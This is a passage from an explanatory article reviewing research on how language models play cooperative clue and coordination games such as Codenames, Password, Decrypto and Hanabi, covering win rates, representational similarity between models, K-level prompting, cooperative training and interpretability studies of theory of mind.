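Llama, as the listener, stopped before reaching the announced number on 0.1 percent of turns with a copy of itself and on 21 percent of turns with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This difference may not be adaptation to a partner, because Sonnet's clues gave Llama many more chances to stop early. The rules require at least one guess, so a listener can stop early only when the number is 2 or more, and Sonnet's numbers averaged 2.0 compared with Llama's 1.3.

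Stephenson and colleagues also had the models play the full game with two teams, and concluded that taking more risks than the opponent helps a team win. Sonnet had the best win rate among the teams that went first (57 percent). But GPT-4o won slightly more often than Sonnet over both starting positions (55 against 53.5 percent). Gemini, the second most ambitious speaker of the four, won least often. Four models are too few to say how much risk a speaker should take.

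Language models also lose games through failures that have nothing to do with the partner. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes an arena where language models play Codenames two against two. In a game logged in August 2025, a speaker gave the clue "metal: 3", the listener found BRASS and PLANT, and the team lost the rest of its turn because the listener's next response wasn't a valid guess.

### Boards on which the obvious clue fails

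In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) tested 14 models in early 2025 on 130 boards whose words they controlled. Each model played both speaker and listener against a scripted opponent that normally uncovered one of its own words per turn. A team with nine words to find against the opponent's eight therefore loses if it finds only one per turn.

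The best result was o3-mini's, which won 49 percent of the boards. DeepSeek-R1 won 53 percent of the games it completed, but broke the formatting rules on about 15 percent of the boards. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 15 percent of the boards. The table shows the share of completed games that four of the models won on some of the board types:

| Boards | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
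|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each category belongs to one team | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Categories split among the teams | 20% | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| No assassin | 70% | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Five assassins | 20% | 38% | 30% | 10% |
| Opponent uncovers two words per turn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The two rows on categories, such as birds and kitchen utensils, are the most relevant to association. When all the birds belong to one team, "bird" is a perfect clue, and a speaker can find it without thinking about the listener. If the birds are split, the same clue also fits the opponent's words or the assassin, so the speaker has to compare the targets with the words to avoid.

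The models' collapse on the split boards is what we'd expect from speakers that follow the strongest association, but it isn't proof, because those boards are hard for anyone. Even a speaker that predicted its listener perfectly might find only clues that each fit one word, and so lose the race. No people played the boards, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the models. There were also only ten boards of each type, so one game moves a score by at least ten points.

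Comparing the words speakers intended with the words listeners guessed gives better evidence. Speakers had to list their targets, which the listener didn't see. On the first turn, o3-mini aimed at more than four words on average, but its listener guessed considerably fewer. In Stephenson and colleagues' games, o3-mini announced 3.4 words per turn and its listener made 2.0 guesses. The listener was a copy of the speaker, so a speaker that simulated its listener accurately would have predicted that it would stop sooner and announced smaller numbers.

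Most models did better on boards of rare nouns than on boards of common ones, so vocabulary doesn't seem to have limited their performance. Hakimov and colleagues had expected the rare nouns to be harder, as they are for people.

### Similar models guess each other's words

Different language models may work well together because they learned from much of the same text. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that represent language in similar ways also interpret each other's clues correctly. They used 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model gave clues to every model, including a copy of itself, for a total of 529 ordered pairs.

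The game is a simpler version of Password. The speaker receives a letter, picks a secret word starting with that letter, and gives a one-word hint. The listener sees the letter and the hint and makes one guess. A game has 26 rounds, one for each letter, with no feedback between them.

Potter and colleagues measured the similarity between models independently of the game. They gave both models the same texts and recorded the activity of each layer. Two layers count as similar if texts that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. This measure, called centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1. Averaging it over all pairs of layers gives one score for each pair of models, and these scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92.

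They then fitted the equation

Y = a + b × similarity + u + v + error,

where Y is the number of correct guesses, and u and v capture how well each of the two models does in general. The coefficient b therefore measures the effect of similarity beyond having a good speaker or a good listener. Correct guesses rose by about 66 percent between the least and most similar pairs. If a dissimilar pair guessed 10 of the 26 words, a very similar one would be expected to guess about 17.

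Across the study's four cooperation games combined, similarity was still the strongest predictor of cooperation after controlling for whether the models were identical, belonged to the same family, used the same tokenizer, or differed in size, so the effect did not come only from copies playing with copies. Similarity in the earliest third of the layers predicted cooperation best. Potter and colleagues suggest that the reason is a shared understanding of basic word meanings.

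Potter and colleagues argue that success isn't a trivial result of similarity between speaker and listener, since giving a clue and interpreting one are different tasks. An example from Password supports them: "money" may be a speaker's first association with "bank", but "teller" is a better clue, even for a listener with identical associations. But here the speaker chooses the secret word, so it can pick one like "groom", whose first association also leads back to it, and then shared vocabulary is enough.

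The other games include a two-player version of the two-thirds guessing contest, where word meanings matter much less and predicting the partner matters more. Similarity raised scores there by only 3 to 5 percent, and the effect disappeared after Potter and colleagues accounted for how close the players' numbers were. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, which bunches most scores together by deducting only one point for each unit by which a player misses. Still, the word-guessing result is at least as consistent with shared vocabulary as with models reasoning about each other.

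Stephenson and colleagues' results for mixed pairs should be interpreted cautiously. GPT-4o and Claude may do well together because they have similar associations, as the large and small versions of GloVe did, and might do worse with a partner whose associations are less similar.

### Eavesdroppers and hidden cards

Some clue games make shared vocabulary less useful by giving the listeners different information. In the board game Decrypto, two partners know four numbered keywords that an eavesdropper can't see. Each round, the speaker draws a three-digit code and gives one clue for each digit, and both the partner and the eavesdropper try to work out the code. The eavesdropper then learns the code, and so collects more clues to each keyword as the game goes on.

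Suppose keyword 2 is "moon". "Lunar" is a safe clue for the partner, but if "crater" and "tide" have already been clues for 2, "lunar" gives the keyword away. The speaker needs a clue that works for someone who knows the keyword and fails for someone who knows only the earlier clues, which requires modeling both listeners at once. The word most strongly associated with the keyword is often the worst choice.

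*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses Decrypto to test language models, including in play with people. It also adapts two classic psychology experiments to the game to measure theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe or want. In mid-2025, the leading reasoning models did significantly worse on these adapted experiments than older models. Training that improved other kinds of reasoning had evidently not improved this kind, at least at that time. A model could still fail the experiments and play the game well.

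Hanabi also gives each player different information, and two benchmarks test language models on it. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) evaluates both how the models play and whether they can infer the reasons behind their partners' moves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) supplies two datasets, HanabiLogs and HanabiRewards, and models trained on the second. According to the paper, earlier studies of language models in Hanabi left out set-up details, which makes their scores hard to reproduce or compare.

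The scores of the Hanabi programs that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote in 2026 show how well each model worked out a system of hints in advance, because a program's rules are fixed before the game. They don't show whether the model would revise its view of a partner during play.

### Changing what the partner knows

The most direct test of the association account keeps the words fixed. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the same four words and asked them to choose the same one without communicating. Each copy has to predict the other's choice, as in the £10 and £9 matching game.

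Each player has a job. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompts tell both players who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches |
| The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the partner's job | scalpel |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle |

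When the tailor and the surgeon know each other's jobs, "stitches" fits both. When only the tailor knows, the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing as the partner's trade, so the tailor should choose the surgeon's word. When neither knows, each should rule out the words linked to their own job and choose the one linked to neither job. A player that chooses by association with its own job would give the same answer in all three cases.

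Level-k reasoning doesn't easily produce all of these answers. Suppose a level-0 player chooses the word for their own job. When both players know both jobs, the level-1 tailor says "scalpel" to match the surgeon, while the level-1 surgeon says "fabric" to match the tailor. At level 2, each returns to the word for their own job, so two players at the same level never match. A team that asked which word suits both members would choose "stitches". Level-k reasoning does better when only the tailor knows both jobs, since a level-1 tailor and a level-0 surgeon both say "scalpel".

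In the summer of 2026, Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games, testing 14 models on ten scenarios with three prompts for each scenario. One prompt asked only for the answer, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked the model to think about what the other player knew. Two players choosing at random would both arrive at the expected word one time in 16.

Gemini 3.1 Pro met on the expected word in nearly every game when one or both players knew both jobs, whatever the prompt. When neither player knew the other's job, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models, which were smaller, met on the expected word in fewer than half of the games even when both players knew both jobs. When only one player knew both, they met on it in 20 to 30 percent of games. These failures usually happened because the informed player chose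 its own word or the shared one, as if its partner also knew both jobs. When neither player was informed, the smaller models met on the expected word in 10 to 30 percent of games with the most helpful prompt and close to zero with the others.

Gemini's switch from "stitches" to "scalpel" is hard to explain by word association, because only the description of the partner's knowledge had changed. It is the best evidence among these studies that a language model can take account of what a partner knows. This ability was uncommon in the models tested, which had 1 to 31 billion parameters apart from the two Gemini models.

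However, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have found the expected word more easily because it wrote the scenarios and decided which word fits two jobs and which fits neither. This is less of a concern for the switch itself, because Gemini still had to change its answer when the partner's knowledge changed. Gemini also judged the quality of the models' written reasoning, and Rocca and colleagues have yet to check its judgements formally.

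The expected answers are also partly a matter of opinion. A surgeon and a tailor who know nothing about each other might reasonably settle on "stitches" because it connects two of the other words. Rocca and colleagues count a match on any word but the expected one as accidental, and plan to test which words people choose. Until then, a low score in the last situation may partly reflect a different view of which word stands out.

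### Asking a model to predict the other players

Researchers have also tried to add levels from outside instead of waiting for models to develop them. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, do this by calling the model several times. Their K = 1 player responds to the situation without predicting anyone, so it is at level 0 in the terms used here, K = 2 is level 1, and K = 3 is level 2. A level-1 player works like this:

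1. For each other player, start a new session of the model and give it the state of the game and that player's past moves.
2. Ask what that player will do next.
3. Give all the predictions to the model and ask it to choose its own move.

A level-2 player replaces step 2 with the whole level-1 procedure, so it predicts players who are predicting others. The number of model calls grows quickly with each level. With five players, a level-1 move takes five calls, and a level-2 move takes 21 if no prediction is reused.

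The main tests used GPT-4. In one, five players guessed 80 percent of the average number over ten rounds, and in another they bid for scarce water to survive for ten days. The table shows averages over opponents that used various prompting methods:

| Player's method | Rounds won, guessing game | Days survived, auction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 16% | 6.5 |
| Reason step by step | 32% | 7.4 |
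| Predict the others within one session | 40% | 6.2 |
| Predict each player in a new session (level 1) | 65% | 9.0 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that asking a model to consider its opponents helps less than simulating each of them separately. Zhang and colleagues also found that the separate predictions were more accurate from the first round and improved as the game went on.

Zhang and colleagues estimate depth from the average first guess by solving 50 × 0.8^d = average guess for d. GPT-4 guessed 47.3 when it answered directly, 38.4 at level 1 and 32.8 at level 2, which gives depths of 0.25, 1.18 and 1.89. Each added level raised the depth by a bit less than the intended one step. Readers of financial newspapers who played a similar contest had a depth of 1.91, close to GPT-4's at level 2. This doesn't show that they reasoned similarly, since the readers may have been a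 mixture of shallow and deep reasoners.

Reasoning one level deeper than the opponent helped, but reasoning further than that did not, as in Nagel's contests. Against level-1 opponents, a level-2 player won 60 percent of rounds and a level-1 player won 52 percent. Against opponents who answered directly, the level-2 player won 77 percent and the level-1 player won 82 percent.

These tests were mostly competitive. Only one player could win each round of the guessing game or each day's water, and in a negotiation test, the player who got the better deal won. The method won 59 percent of negotiations, against 54 percent for step-by-step reasoning. In a broader test of social scenarios, the method made no significant difference with GPT-4o, though it helped Llama 3.1 70B.

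The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why gains in competition may not carry over to cooperation. Two players at K = 1 both cooperated in all ten games, whereas two at K = 4 betrayed each other in nine of ten. Players who predict a partner more deeply get better at pursuing whatever payoff they are given. The same ability should help in a game like Codenames, where partners share every payoff, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a game.

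The method would also need to change for a clue-giver. It predicts what others will do before the player chooses, which suits games where everyone moves at once. But a listener's guess depends on the clue, so the clue-giver would have to simulate a guess for each clue it considers, as the Codenames programs do with their embeddings.

Stephenson and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of GPT-4 playing Codenames, in which prompts for step-by-step reasoning and self-correction made the model's clues riskier or more cautious but didn't significantly improve its results.

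### Training on a cooperative clue game

Training is another way to add reasoning about a partner. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) rewards a language model for giving and interpreting clues in Codenames. It separates the two tasks, and an automatic procedure, not a partner, produces the listener's clues. A model trained this way can learn which words go together, but the listener has no speaker whose reasoning it could learn to predict.

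In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) train language models on a two-player game called Cooperative RSA. Both players see a list of objects, such as a dry, blue, smooth circle and a wet, blue, smooth circle. The speaker names one feature of the target per turn, and the listener tries to identify the target in as few turns as possible. An RSA-style calculation gives the number of turns two rational players would need.

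If the rational number of turns is m and the target has n relevant features, a successful game of T turns earns approximately

((n − T) / (n − m))² when T is greater than m.

With m = 2 and n = 4, finishing in two turns earns 1, three turns earns 0.25 and four turns earns almost nothing. A game that ends in T turns, with T below m, earns (T/m)², so a correct guess after one turn earns 0.25. The reward therefore favours a pair that plays as the RSA calculation predicts over one that guesses correctly by luck.

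The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to copy 15,000 dialogues. The RSA calculation chose the moves, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 put them into words.
2. Two copies of the model play each other, and the program records the games and rewards.
3. The model learns from the recorded games by reinforcement learning, with an extra term in the update.

The extra term estimates how a change in one player would alter the partner's next learning update, and how that would affect the first player's reward. It models how the partner will learn, not how the partner will interpret a clue. Any RSA-style reasoning in the trained model more likely comes from the dialogues and the reward.

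Wang and colleagues trained two open models and found that pairs including one trained with foresight earned higher rewards in Cooperative RSA, slightly more so when it was the listener. They then tested whether the training carried over to seven game-theory tasks. The scores are averages on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training on Cooperative RSA | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
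| Copying dialogues | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Copying, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning with foresight | 59.3 | 62.0 |

The averages for untrained models are recalculated from the seven task scores. The published average for Qwen, 51.5, doesn't match its task scores and makes copying dialogues appear to add seven points instead of less than one. Foresight still has the best average for both models, 3.1 and 1.3 points above ordinary reinforcement learning.

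Wang and colleagues chose the seven tasks because each player in them tries to maximise their own payoff, so the results show that practice in a cooperative clue game can help with other kinds of strategic games, but not that the trained models would understand an unfamiliar partner's clues. In the cooperative game, all the partners had some version of the same training, the condition under which Hanabi agents develop private codes.

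### Shared mechanisms inside the models

Games show only a model's moves, so some researchers have looked inside the models for signs of reasoning about minds. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Shared mechanisms would be evidence against the idea that models pass pragmatic tests through memorised associations alone.

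Tsvilodub and colleagues first compared the accuracy of 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. The two were correlated at 0.68, and accuracy on theory of mind predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than scores on two general language tests did. This could happen without shared mechanisms if larger, better-trained models are better at everything, so the researchers also intervened in 20 of the models.

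Tsvilodub and colleagues gave each model pairs of stories that differed in whether the answer depends on a mental state. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look. In another, a printed bus schedule is out of date, and the model has to say what the schedule shows. They identified the internal units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1 percent of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose responses hardly differed between the two kinds.

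Switching off the story-sensitive units lowered accuracy on theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the comparison units did, and had no reliable effect on the general language tests. This supports the idea that theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery, but the extra loss was small. On the statistical model's scale, accuracy on pragmatics fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the comparison units off. The loss in pragmatics was also not reliably greater than the loss in general language ability.

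The choice of stories made a large difference. Only three of the eight ways of selecting units produced the extra loss in both areas. Selecting units with stories about whether a speaker was being ironic or deceitful, which seem closest to pragmatics, did not.

Switching off the same units also hurt the models' ability to track where objects are, about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. This makes it harder to tell what the units do. A model has to remember that Tom's keys moved, so perhaps the units support this kind of tracking. It would be useful in Hanabi or Decrypto, where players must remember who has seen what, but it isn't the same as predicting how a partner will choose or interpret a clue.

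The questions were also multiple choice and publicly available, some of them for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-5 to write new stories for finding the units, but they measured the effect of switching the units off on the existing question sets. Repeating the measurement during a game would avoid much of this problem. If switching off the units made a Codenames speaker more likely to give clues like "spark" when BOLT is the assassin, while its clues still fitted the targets as well as before, that would link the units to the part of the task that a level-0 speaker leaves out.
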